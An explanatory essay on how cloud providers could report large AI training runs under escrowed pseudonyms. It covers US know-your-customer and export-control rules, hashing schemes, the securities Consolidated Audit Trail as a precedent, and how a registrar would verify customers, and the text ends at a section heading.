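# Pseudonymous reporting of large AI training runs, with escrowed identities and conditional unmasking

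## What governments learn about large training runs, and what a pseudonymous report would change

Under pseudonymous reporting, a possible form of AI regulation, a cloud provider (a company that rents out computing power) would tell a regulator that a customer is training a very large AI model, but would give a pseudonym in place of the customer's name. The pseudonym would stay the same from report to report, so the regulator could follow one customer over time. Someone outside the regulator would hold the means of recovering the name, and could do so only with a warrant or when a condition fixed in advance is met. Cryptographers call this arrangement identity escrow.

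No country appears to have adopted such a scheme or anyone to have published a complete design for one, but the parts exist separately. Cryptographers worked out how to escrow identities in the 1990s, and banks have long had to check who their customers are. Since 2023, US officials and researchers have debated a version of the report that names the customer, and the pseudonymous version only makes sense as a response to that proposal.

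### What a provider can see

A model learns from data during training. Chips repeatedly run examples through the model, measure its errors and adjust its internal numbers, for weeks or months. People in the field usually measure a run's size by its total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), which they call compute. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) puts the growth in training compute since 2010 at a factor of 55 million. Legal thresholds are now set at 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the think tank IFP. At that speed, one H100 would need about 1,600 years to reach 10^26 operations.

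Developers use thousands or tens of thousands of chips at once for a large training run, and many rent them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) attribute the renting to the upfront cost of building data centers and to economies of scale. Some AI companies run their own data centers or have an exclusive deal with a giant cloud company. Heim and colleagues propose treating in-house computing as if a provider supplied it, so that a company cannot avoid the rules by not listing itself as a customer. A pseudonym does little to hide such a company, because a report from a data center with one tenant identifies the tenant.

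A hypothetical company, Alder, trains one model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, split across three clouds in portions of 5, 4 and 3 × 10^25. If its H100s deliver 40 percent of their rated speed, the run takes about 42 million chip-hours, or some 19,500 chips for 90 days. IFP puts the median rental price of a server with eight H200s, which compute as fast as H100s, at $22.58. If that is an hourly rate, Alder's bill comes to about $119 million, which makes it too large a customer for any provider to overlook.

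Each provider knows whom it invoices, which chips the customer has and for how many hours. Egan and Heim base their proposal on the fact that providers bill in chip-hours, which can be converted into operations. The provider multiplies the chip-hours by 3,600 to get seconds, then by the chip's rated speed and the share of that speed the chip actually delivers. The provider has to estimate this last factor. Alder's largest portion is invoiced as about 17.5 million chip-hours. A provider that guesses 30 percent would report 3.75 × 10^25 operations, and one that guesses 50 percent would report 6.25 × 10^25. Measurements from the hardware can narrow the guess. Providers can also see how much data moves between chips. Thousands of chips exchange results continually in a training run, which produces a different pattern of traffic from a service that answers users' questions.

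Heim and colleagues conclude that providers could probably learn to tell large-scale training from other work, and to count the compute it uses, without reading the customer's code or data. To learn what kind of data went into the model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, a provider would need either direct access to code and data or a more developed form of "confidential computing", in which the customer proves such facts without showing the data. They would therefore have providers secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify customers and their workloads, and in some cases cut off those who break the rules. Reporting to the authorities is a further step that a law or regulation has to require.

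A provider can also see only the computing done on its own machines, so none of Alder's three cloud providers sees 10^26 operations. Splitting a run to keep each part below a reporting threshold is called compute structuring, and the researchers Seferis and Fist argue that it is likely detectable.

### Reporting rules in December 2026

The United States came close to requiring named reports from cloud providers. In Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to propose a rule for cloud companies with foreign customers. The department published that proposal, the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024), on 29 January.

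The rule would have required providers to run a know-your-customer (KYC) check before opening an account for a foreign customer. They would have had to collect the customer's name, address, contact details and source of payment, and the names of its beneficial owners, meaning anyone with substantial control or at least a 25 percent stake. The rule would not have applied to a customer that was a US person and had only US persons as owners.

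On top of this came the training report. A provider had 15 calendar days to file one after learning of a transaction, by or for a foreign person, that could result in the training of a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The proposal left the technical definition of such a model to later interpretive rules. The report repeated the customer's identity, down to the IP addresses it used, and then described the run:

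- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and completion dates
- training practices, including the model of chip
- how the customer protects the trained model's weights (the numbers that make it up), and any serious security breach in the past four years

President Trump revoked Order 14110, which the training report was meant to carry out, on 20 January 2025. The KYC check also rested on Order 13984 of January 2021, which the revocation did not affect. In March 2025, AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the whole proposed rule as not enacted, and no final version appears to have followed. If none has, no US provider has to file the report.

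Providers have, however, faced an export control since 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, took the view in 2009 and again in 2014 that export rules did not cover providing cloud computing, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore remotely use chips that nobody could ship to it without a license. In January 2026, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) partly departed from this position by requiring buyers of certain chips licensed for export to China to screen their own customers and keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

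The November rule goes much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced AI chips to an overseas data center when the sender knows that the center will supply a "significant" volume of compute to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), such as China. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). The duty can arise long after the sale, because the rule also covers data centers that take on such a customer later, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027,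 to get a license. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

IFP explains TPP as the number of bits in the number format multiplied by the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second. For the H100 the conversion runs:

8 × 1,979 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96 chips

So the limit allows at most 757 H100s, which is a small cluster by current standards. It differs in kind from the 10^26 limit because TPP measures how fast the chips can work, regardless of how long they run. At 40 percent of rated speed, 757 H100s would need a little over six months to perform 10^25 operations and more than five years to perform 10^26.

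The limit applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by spreading one customer over three linked sites. It is much less clear whether three rival clouds count as linked because one customer's software joins them, as Alder's does.

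The rule requires sellers and data centers to identify their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership, but it produces little reporting about training. BIS learns of a customer mainly when someone applies for a license, and the regular reports cover hardware. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also need a license, unless they go to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. That exemption depends on reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

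Duties that depend on the size of a training run fall on developers, who must comply under their own names. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and requires large developers above it to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold as California, and none of the three laws requires cloud providers to file reports.

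Three federal proposals before Congress in December 2026 would each create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

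Regulators therefore depend on what developers choose to declare. Heim and colleagues warn that self-reporting may be unreliable because companies have growing incentives to obscure their results. If Alder did not report its run, the government would have no other record to check, although three cloud providers would hold the invoices.

### The argument over names

Egan and Heim propose that the provider supply that second record. In their scheme, the government sets a threshold in total operations and revises it as training methods improve. Providers verify the identities of customers above the threshold, watch for fraud, keep records, and report to the government any customer that fits an official "high-risk" profile.

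Their best argument comes from export control. Once a chip has left the country, nobody can recall it or control its use, and chips exported a few at a time can add up to a large cluster. A cloud provider, by contrast, can see how much a customer uses and can switch off access. They therefore prefer targeted limits to a blanket ban on Chinese customers, which they think would reduce US companies' market share and push China toward its own suppliers. But targeted limits work only if someone knows who the customer is. Alder's smallest portion uses about 4,900 H100s, or some 77 million TPP, more than six times the November limit. If the machines are overseas, supplying chips for this workload requires a license when Alder's parent company is headquartered in Shanghai, but this control does not apply to the same workload when the parent is in Ohio.

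The other benefits they list depend less on names. To get warning of a sudden jump in AI capability, or to understand the industry, a regulator needs to know how large the runs are, when they happen and whether the same customer keeps coming back. It does need names to talk to a developer about a dangerous model or to check whether a company has kept its voluntary commitments, but only those of the few customers concerned.

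Egan and Heim answer the privacy concern by saying that the provider already holds the usage data, so nothing more has to be disclosed. That is true of the provider, but not of the government. Alder gives its supplier certain facts under a contract, and once the supplier files them, they are in a state database, where officials can pass them to other agencies and intruders can steal them. From the report in the 2024 proposal, a competitor could use the operation count and completion date to work out roughly how big Alder's next model is and when to expect it, and an attacker could learn from the breach history where Alder has been weak. The report began with the customer's full name, even though the proposal required providers to protect customer records, by encryption or other means, from staff with no need to see them. The proposal also defined "disassociability" as processing data without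 tying it to individuals or devices more than operations require.

Heim and colleagues expect that oversight through cloud providers could make it harder for US companies to sell cloud services abroad, particularly to public bodies. A European ministry, for example, has a reason to avoid a supplier that reports it by name to the US government. Heim and colleagues also expect that developers may move to laxer jurisdictions unless many countries join in.

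Neither side's argument requires a name in every report. The trade-secret objection is mostly to disclosing a name together with a schedule. Export control requires only knowing where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, which someone other than the regulator could certify.

### How a pseudonymous report would work

The scheme is essentially the 2024 proposal with the fields about the training run kept and the fields about the customer replaced by a pseudonym. It combines known parts. The closest policy forerunners are Egan and Heim's KYC scheme and Heim and colleagues' account of providers as intermediaries, which both aim to protect privacy but rely on identified customers. The cryptography is older. David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced group signatures in 1991, which let a member of a group sign a message without showing which member signed, while a designated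 party can still find out. Joe Kilian and Erez Petrank set out identity escrow in 1998. Some digital currency designs make a similar compromise, keeping small payments private but identifying the people behind large ones.

Alder would first go to a registrar, which checks its legal identity and its owners and issues it a digital credential. It would then rent from its three cloud providers as before. Each provider knows Alder by name but reports its own portion of the run under a pseudonym made from the credential. The regulator receives three reports, of 5, 4 and 3 × 10^25 operations. If the pseudonyms match, it can add these up to 1.2 × 10^26 and see that one customer has passed 10^26, which no single provider could see. It still does not know that the customer is Alder. Finding out is called unmasking, and it requires a key-holder, a person or body with all or part of the secret key that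 turns a pseudonym back into a legal identity.

| Party | What it sees | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider (each of three clouds) | Alder's name and payments; chips, hours and traffic on its own machines | Alder's use of the other two clouds |
| Registrar | Alder's legal identity and owners | The size and timing of Alder's runs |
| Regulator | Operations and dates from all three clouds, under matching pseudonyms | Alder's name, until unmasking |
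| Key-holder | The identity behind a pseudonym it has lawful grounds to open | The training reports, apart from what an unmasking request contains |

The separation in the table holds only while the parties keep their records apart. A registrar that also ran the regulator's database could match names to reports on its own.

One route to unmasking is a warrant, where the regulator takes its evidence to a judge, who can order the key-holder to unmask only that pseudonym. A judge can weigh circumstances that nobody foresaw, but the process takes time, and the regulator has to justify its suspicion of a company it cannot name. The other route is a trigger, a condition set in advance that permits or causes unmasking when it is met. The condition might be that a pseudonym's total has passed 10^26 and no developer has declared a matching run within 30 days. A trigger can work quickly and treats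 every customer alike, provided that someone can measure the condition reliably. The uncertain figure in the chip-hour conversion shows how hard that could be for a run near the threshold. Either route protects Alder only to the extent that the law also restricts the government's access to the three clouds' own customer files.

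## What a pseudonymous report contains and what it gives away

No regulator appears to have published a form for a pseudonymous training report, but the fields can come from what providers already record. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose that providers report large jobs to a central body, and suggest using customer identifiers instead of legal names.

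Suppose Alder trains its model from 1 March to 29 May 2027. The report from its first provider, which handles the largest portion, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pseudonym | K7Q2-94TM-XB31 |
| Provider and site | Cloud 1, Iowa |
| Chips | 8,128 Nvidia H100s |
| Start and end | 1 March to 29 May 2027 |
| Estimated operations | 5.0 × 10^25, at 40 percent of rated speed |
| Type of workload | AI training |

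### Field by field

The pseudonym lets the regulator link this report to those from the other two clouds and to reports on whatever Alder trains in later years. A well-made pseudonym reveals nothing by itself, but it lets a reader combine the other fields across reports, and three reports that would each fit a dozen companies may together fit only one.

The regulator can use the provider and site to identify whom to question and, for export control, which country the machines are in. These details also shorten the list of possible customers, since many cloud deals are public. Heim and colleagues mention OpenAI's collaboration with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google, all of which the companies announced themselves.

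The chip type and number matter most for export control. Alder's 8,128 chips total about 129 million TPP, more than ten times the November limit for data centers that serve Chinese companies. The same entry also reveals Alder's budget. This portion costs about $50 million at the rental price used earlier, about $2.82 per chip-hour.

A regulator can use the dates to see whether jobs on different clouds ran at the same time. As in the 2024 proposal, the dates also reveal roughly when to expect the next model.

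The operation count is the figure that the legal thresholds refer to, and a rough measure of how capable the model will be. It is also redundant:

8,128 chips × 2,160 hours × 3,600 seconds × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 5.0 × 10^25

A regulator can use the redundancy to catch a provider's mistakes. But because of it, rounding the operation count hides nothing if the report also gives the exact chips and dates.

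The workload type separates training from other heavy uses, such as answering users' questions or forecasting the weather. An outsider can learn from it what the customer is doing, and it is the field a provider is most likely to get wrong. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work. Even when no one disguises anything, if a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, ten of them training runs, and the software mistakes 5 percent of the rest for training, the provider will report about 50 customers who are not training anything.

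A pseudonymous report would have to omit two fields from the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, IP addresses and the history of security breaches. IP addresses can be traced to a company's network, and a breach history identifies the company if the press covered any of the breaches. A field for the ultimate parent's home country would be useful for export control, but it would identify the only large developer in a small country.

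### Three simple ways to make a pseudonym

All three clouds have to use the same pseudonym for Alder, or the regulator cannot add up the portions. The simplest pseudonym is a random token, a long random number that the registrar draws and writes next to Alder's name in a table. Neither the name nor the number can be computed from the other. But the table has to exist for as long as anyone may need to unmask a customer, and whoever copies it can unmask all of them.

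Hashing can create pseudonyms without a table. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a random-looking string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to run the function backward. Each cloud could hash Alder's company registration number and get the same pseudonym as the others without contacting them or a registrar.

An official, or a thief with a copy of the reports, can identify Alder without running the function backward. Company registers are public, and a large one has about five million entries. Either of them can download the register, hash every registration number and look for Alder's pseudonym among the results. At ten million hashes a second, which a good desktop computer can manage, this takes half a second. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible outputs, but that doesn't prevent the search, because only five million inputs,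 or about 2^22, could have produced this pseudonym.

A deliberately slow hash function offers limited protection. If each hash takes one second, searching the whole register takes 58 days on one computer or 83 minutes on a thousand. Someone looking for a frontier developer would start with a shortlist instead, and checking 50 companies takes 50 seconds on one computer.

A keyed hash, of which HMAC is the standard kind, mixes a secret key into the calculation:

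pseudonym = HMAC(key, registration number)

Without the key, the search through the register fails. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and trying them all at a billion billion per second would take about ten trillion years. With the key, the search again takes half a second and finds the name behind every pseudonym. The key therefore reveals as much as the whole lookup table would, but it is only 16 bytes long, which makes it easier to lock away and also easier to steal.

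Who has the key then matters a great deal. If the three clouds share it, each can unmask the others' customers in any report it sees. If each cloud has its own key, Alder looks like three smaller customers. If only the registrar has the key, the pseudonyms match across clouds and the clouds learn nothing new, but a single office can unmask anyone without leaving a trace in the reports. A warrant requirement would depend entirely on that office obeying it. Group signatures, and cryptographic tags that match across providers, are attempts to avoid these problems.

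### The Consolidated Audit Trail

US securities regulators already run a pseudonymous reporting system far larger than AI training would need. This system, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), records orders in US stocks and listed options. It deals with the same difficulty that Alder's three clouds create, because one investor can trade through several brokers on many exchanges.

For decades, regulators who wanted to know who was behind a trade sent brokers a questionnaire on blue paper. These "blue sheets" became electronic in the late 1980s. Separate audit trails for Nasdaq stocks and for options followed, but regulators still had no practical way to trace an order that brokers had split up and rerouted across markets. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory association to build a single trail. The SEC approved their plan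 in 2016, and they declared the system complete in July 2024.

The plan originally called for investors' social security numbers. In 2020 the SEC let the exchanges use a derived identifier instead, the CAT Customer-ID or CCID. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) describes how the system makes one:

1. The broker transforms the customer's tax number into an interim value, the transformed identifier (TID), and submits it separately from the customer's other details.
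2. An isolated database, which only a few approved staff may enter, transforms the TID again into a CCID. The broker never learns the CCID.
3. The system attaches the CCID to the customer's orders from every broker, and regulators can then search by it.

The first step has the weakness of the plain hash. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, pointed out that there are only a billion possible social security numbers. Anyone with the TIDs could apply SHA-256 to every possible number and compare the results, which would take 100 seconds at the rate assumed above. The group asked that each TID be deleted once its CCID exists. The exchanges replied that the system would then not recognize returning customers and would issue a new CCID each time. The SEC agreed with the exchanges and relied instead on the isolation of the database.

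Their reply implies that the system looks CCIDs up in a table. If it computed them with a keyed hash instead, the same TID would always give the same CCID, so there would be no need to store the TIDs, but someone would have to guard the key.

From the start, the CAT kept names and addresses in a separate database from the orders. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report names, addresses and birth years for people with US tax numbers. According to Markets Media's *SEC Removes Personally Identifiable Information from CAT* (2025), it did so because intruders could use these details to impersonate customers or brokers and get into accounts. The January 2026 order extended the change to foreigners and legal entities, dropped employers' tax numbers from the customer records, and provided for deleting the data already collected. The exchanges expected to save $7 million to $9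 million a year.

Regulators can still get the name behind a CCID by asking the broker. The CCID is linked to the labels that brokers give their accounts, so a regulator can see which broker to ask, and brokers must provide such records on request. No judge or independent key-holder is involved. CAT LLC (2025), the company through which the exchanges run the system, cited this continuing access as a reason to remove the names. Better Markets, an advocacy group, objected that the SEC would be slower to spot manipulation and identify those responsible. In SEC staff's experience, asking a broker can take significantly longer than looking up a name, but the delay does not generally hinder investigations.

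So the CAT protects investors mainly against a break-in at the central database, and much less against the regulators. Legal entities with a Legal Entity Identifier get even less protection, because the CAT keeps this code and regulators can look up the entity's name in a public register. This applied to less than 1 percent of US legal entities (37,627 of about 4.2 million) but a quarter of the 143,793 foreign ones.

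Regulators who already have someone's tax number can also enter it and find the CCID. This lets them look up a suspect among millions of investors, but with only 20 AI developers, an official could enter all 20 numbers in a few minutes and identify every developer. A regulator of AI training should not have this search function if the pseudonyms are meant to hide developers' identities.

The system also sometimes fails to link a customer's trades. Foreign investors may have several government identity numbers, and if they give different ones to different brokers, they get several CCIDs. The SEC removed names and addresses even though it acknowledged that they had helped regulators notice this.

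The court fights have been at least partly about money. In 2016 the SEC estimated that the trail would cost $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Savings brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's 2023 decision on how to divide the costs, in a case brought by the American Securities Association. The court called the decision arbitrary and capricious but left the system intact, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025).

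The association and the trading firm Citadel Securities have since challenged another SEC order on the trail. *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (Cotton, 2026) supported them. On 14 July the Eleventh Circuit (2026) denied a stay.

Even the CCID may be abolished. The exchanges have sought comments on the idea, and the SEC asked in its April 2026 concept release for cheaper ways to follow a customer across brokers. Industry groups worried that regulators without CCIDs would send brokers many more inquiries.

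In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the trail from the 29 exchanges and associations and run it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would still report substantially the same data, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), and comments are due by 25 January 2027. The brokers' trade group SIFMA supports the move (Traders Magazine, *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2026). If the SEC took over the whole system as it stands, it would own the database that makes the pseudonyms as well as search the pseudonymous orders, but the brokers would still hold the names.

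### How long a pseudonym should last

SIFMA has also complained that the CCID is permanent. Once regulators have learned who is behind a CCID, they can in theory follow that investor's trades forever, including trades unrelated to the original inquiry. The SEC responded that its rules on access and logging are enough to prevent misuse. The exchanges may now delete data older than three years, which limits how far back regulators can look but doesn't stop them from following future trades.

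For AI training, a permanent pseudonym would let a regulator see a customer's runs grow from year to year, or notice a customer who keeps stopping just short of the threshold. But a single unmasking or correct guess would identify Alder in every report its providers have filed or will file.

Changing the pseudonym every year limits the damage, and is easy to do by adding the year to the registration number before hashing. But suppose Alder starts its 90-day run on 1 December. The three clouds together would report 4.1 × 10^25 operations under the old pseudonym and 7.9 × 10^25 under the new one, and neither total reaches 10^26. Developers who knew the date of the change could schedule their runs across it to keep both totals below 10^26.

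Each report could carry two pseudonyms, one for the calendar year and one for the year from July to June, so that any run shorter than six months falls entirely within one period. But these overlapping periods would let readers link a customer's pseudonyms over time. A report from autumn 2027 would link the 2027 pseudonym to the one for July 2027 to June 2028, a report from the following spring would link that one to the 2028 pseudonym, and so on. A customer who trains something every half-year would in effect have a permanent pseudonym again.

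A separate pseudonym for each model would let the regulator add up Alder's three portions without learning the company's history. However, someone has to decide what counts as one model, and the customer is best placed to know. Alder could declare three projects, and the regulator would have to trust the company it was trying to check. Seferis and Fist describe a further complication, in which a developer trains a model partway, then continues from the saved weights as a new job with another account or provider.

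They also put a typical frontier run at about 100 days and assume that no developer will want to spend more than about 18 months on one. A reasonable compromise would be to keep each pseudonym for two or three years, delete reports after the same time, and give a new pseudonym to any customer whose unmasking turns up nothing wrong. This compromise uses ordinary rules but is not taken from any published scheme. A run in progress would keep the pseudonym it started with. Alder could still stop a run on the day of the change and restart it as a new job, but only once every few years instead of every December.

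### When the contents name the customer

The rest of the report may identify Alder despite all this effort. Very few companies train models of this size. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host such runs, and put the cost of training a frontier model at around $100 million. Suppose 20 companies could have paid for Alder's run. Five yes-or-no facts can separate up to 32 candidates, and the report gives a cloud, a site, a chip model, a schedule and a size. Readers can match these details to a company using news about cloud deals and model launches.

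The scheme is meant to let the regulator recognize law-abiding developers. A regulator wants the providers' reports mainly to check whether developers have declared their runs. If Alder declares a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and finished at the end of May, and the database contains a pseudonym with the same total and dates, the regulator knows that the pseudonym is Alder's. Forbidding the comparison would defeat the purpose of the reports. Alder's pseudonym therefore protects it from the regulator only until it files its declaration. If the pseudonym is permanent, the declaration also reveals which earlier runs were Alder's.

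Vaguer reports would help somewhat, but they can't be too vague about operations. If providers reported only that a job fell between 3 × 10^25 and 10^26, Alder's three portions would add up to anything from 9 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26, and the regulator could not tell whether the total had crossed the threshold. The dates and chip count can be less precise. The first provider could report "5 × 10^25 operations, first half of 2027" and keep the daily records and chip count in case the regulator later needs them. A competitor would then learn much less about Alder's launch date. The regulator would lose the easy check on the provider's arithmetic and, for machines overseas, the figure that matters for export control.

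Pseudonyms hide developers' identities better for smaller training runs. At the prices and speeds assumed for Alder, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $99 million, one of 10^25 about $10 million and one of 10^24 about $1 million. Many drug companies, banks and software firms could spend $1 million on a training run without any outsider hearing of it, and little in their reports would distinguish them. Regulators also have the least reason to ask about runs this small.

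A pseudonym still protects some customers whose runs exceed 10^26 operations. If a new company has announced neither a cloud deal nor a model, there is little public information to match to its report. The same is true of an established developer whose run fails, or who trains a model only for internal use, unless the law requires it to declare the run. A pseudonym also keeps the name of the weather forecaster whose simulation looked like AI training out of the regulator's files, unless the forecaster is unmasked.

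A pseudonym gives a well-known developer only legal protection, and only if the law provides it. Officials may be fairly sure that K7Q2-94TM-XB31 is Alder, but the law can forbid them to search the database by company name, share their guess with another agency or act on it before a formal unmasking. Those restrictions would not stop a thief who copied the database from searching it or sharing what they found.

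## Registering the customer behind a pseudonym

When a key-holder unmasks a pseudonym, the regulator gets whatever the registrar recorded when it issued the credential. If the registrar checked carefully, a judge who orders the unmasking of K7Q2-94TM-XB31 learns that Alder trained the model and who owns Alder. If the registrar only required a form and a fee, the judge may learn only the name of a company with a mailbox in Delaware.

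Nobody appears to have published a procedure for registering AI training customers. A workable one could combine the checks banks already make, parts of the 2024 cloud proposal, and digital credentials of a kind already used elsewhere.

### From company papers to a credential

The registrar first needs proof that Alder exists, which it should get directly from the company register because an applicant can forge a certificate. Registers vary in how much they check. Britain's Companies House, for example, began requiring directors to verify their identity only in November 2025.

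The registrar then has to verify that the person applying is authorized to act for Alder. An officer could show a passport and a board resolution, and a second officer could confirm the application. The U.S. Department of Commerce's 2024 proposal required examining signatories only when the ordinary checks failed or raised doubts. That is too lax for an escrow scheme, because an impostor who registers as Alder could make Alder answer for someone else's training runs.

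Third, the registrar identifies the customer's beneficial owners, who are people, and its ultimate parent, which is the company at the top of the ownership chain. It needs to know the owners because a criminal may hide behind a company, and the parent because export control depends on where the parent has its headquarters.

If everything is in order, Alder generates a secret key on its own hardware and keeps it. The registrar then signs the credential, a digital statement that ties the matching public key to the facts the registrar has verified. Alder needs the full check only once. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar separation in China's new identity system for AI agents, which verifies a person once and then links each agent in a separate step.

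Finally, the registrar stores the evidence. The Department of Commerce would have required providers to keep identity records for at least two years after an account closed or the customer last used it. Suppose the registrar keeps records for only those two years, Alder closes its accounts at the end of May 2027, and the regulator keeps reports for three years. From June 2029, the regulator could still hold Alder's reports after the registrar had deleted the record linking the pseudonym to Alder. The registrar should therefore keep the identity record at least as long as anyone keeps the reports. It should also keep dated versions of the record, since a court may ask in 2029 who owned Alder in the spring of 2027.

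Providers will not be able to complete some identity checks. Under the 2024 proposal, they would have to decide in advance when to refuse a customer whose check is incomplete, when to allow restricted use and when to close the account. For AI training, restricted use could mean a cap well below the reporting threshold.

### One credential for each corporate group

One credential per legal person is the wrong rule. If three of Alder's subsidiaries each had a genuine credential, Alder could rent the compute for one portion of its run through each, and the regulator would see three unrelated customers below 10^26. Creating a legal person costs a few hundred dollars in many places, which is very little compared with the roughly $119 million cost of Alder's run.

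Each corporate group, meaning the ultimate parent and everything it controls, has to have one credential. Subsidiaries could still have their own credentials for everyday use if all of them led to the same pseudonym. The rule is awkward to apply to some groups. A joint venture with two equal parents belongs to both groups or to neither. An investment company that controls two independent developers, each training a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, would look like one customer above the threshold. The registrar could correct that false alarm by confirming, without naming them, that the runs belong to separate businesses.

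Subsidiaries usually appear in a group's accounts, but a shell company whose owners conceal the connection does not. A straw customer is a real business that rents computing power for somebody else. It is even harder to catch, because it can pass every check by telling the registrar the truth about itself. He et al. concede the same weakness in the Chinese system, where a straw customer may be a definite legal person but not the one responsible.

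Something like this may have happened in Malaysia. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a subsidiary of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor. A registrar that looked up Speedmatrix's parent would have found Megaspeed and had no reason to record Alibaba's name. In November 2026 the United States added seven companies to its Entity List, an export blacklist, including Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and Apex, a Singapore unit of Alibaba. Alibaba says that Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and that it will fight the listing (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*).

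In Megaspeed's case, the financing revealed more than the ownership chart. Journalists traced a financing link between Alibaba and Megaspeed through units in Singapore and Malaysia, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, and its Singapore office showed no sign of activity when reporters visited in October 2025. A registrar can look for the same signs. Even Alder's smallest portion costs about $30 million, and a company that spends this much should have staff, revenue or investors that account for the spending.

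Resellers buy computing power in bulk and rent it out. If a reseller used its own credential, the regulator would see one very large customer and none of the developers behind it. The reseller should instead count as a provider and report each of its customers under that customer's pseudonym.

The 2024 proposal went some way toward this. US providers would have had to:

- make sure that every foreign reseller ran the same identity checks, under a written program
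- hand that program to the Department of Commerce within ten days of a request
- certify the resellers' programs every year
- drop a reseller within 30 days on learning that it had not fixed its failings

These duties would work only if the provider knew that its customer was a reseller. The proposal also defined a reseller as someone who passes on computing services, so a contractor that trains a model for a client and delivers the finished weights appears to fall outside the definition, although it poses the same problem for the regulator.

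Lent and stolen credentials are easier to deal with because the cloud provider knows its customer's name. The provider can compare the name in the credential with the name on the contract and the bank transfer, which prevents another company from simply borrowing Alder's credential. A thief who has both Alder's key and access to its cloud account could still run jobs as Alder. The registrar therefore needs a list of canceled credentials, which providers should check at the start of a run and throughout it.

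### What existing registers can supply

The most useful starting point is the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that financial regulators introduced after the 2008 crisis. Each legal entity may have only one, and its public record gives the entity's name, address and registration number. The record should also name the direct and ultimate parents, meaning the companies that include the entity in their consolidated accounts, but an entity may leave a parent out for several reasons, including that the parent did not consent. The registrar would keep the LEI in its own files and leave it out of the reports.

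Registers of beneficial owners have become less useful in the United States. A 2021 law required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, more than 99 percent of those covered. Foreign companies registered to do business there must still report, but they don't have to name their American owners. The law never covered companies with more than 20 full-time US employees and more than $5 million in sales, so it would have missed most established AI developers anyway. It did cover shell companies, the ones a registrar would most want to look up.

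EU countries still keep such registers, but the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access to them in November 2022. Under a 2024 directive, authorities and firms with anti-money-laundering duties have access, as do people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate financial crime. A registrar of AI developers might need a change in the law to get routine access.

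The EU is also standardizing identity checks. The *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026), from the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority (AMLA), specify which sources firms may rely on to verify a company's identity and what features electronic identification must have. A registrar could adopt these standards to verify AI developers.

### Proving a fact without giving a name

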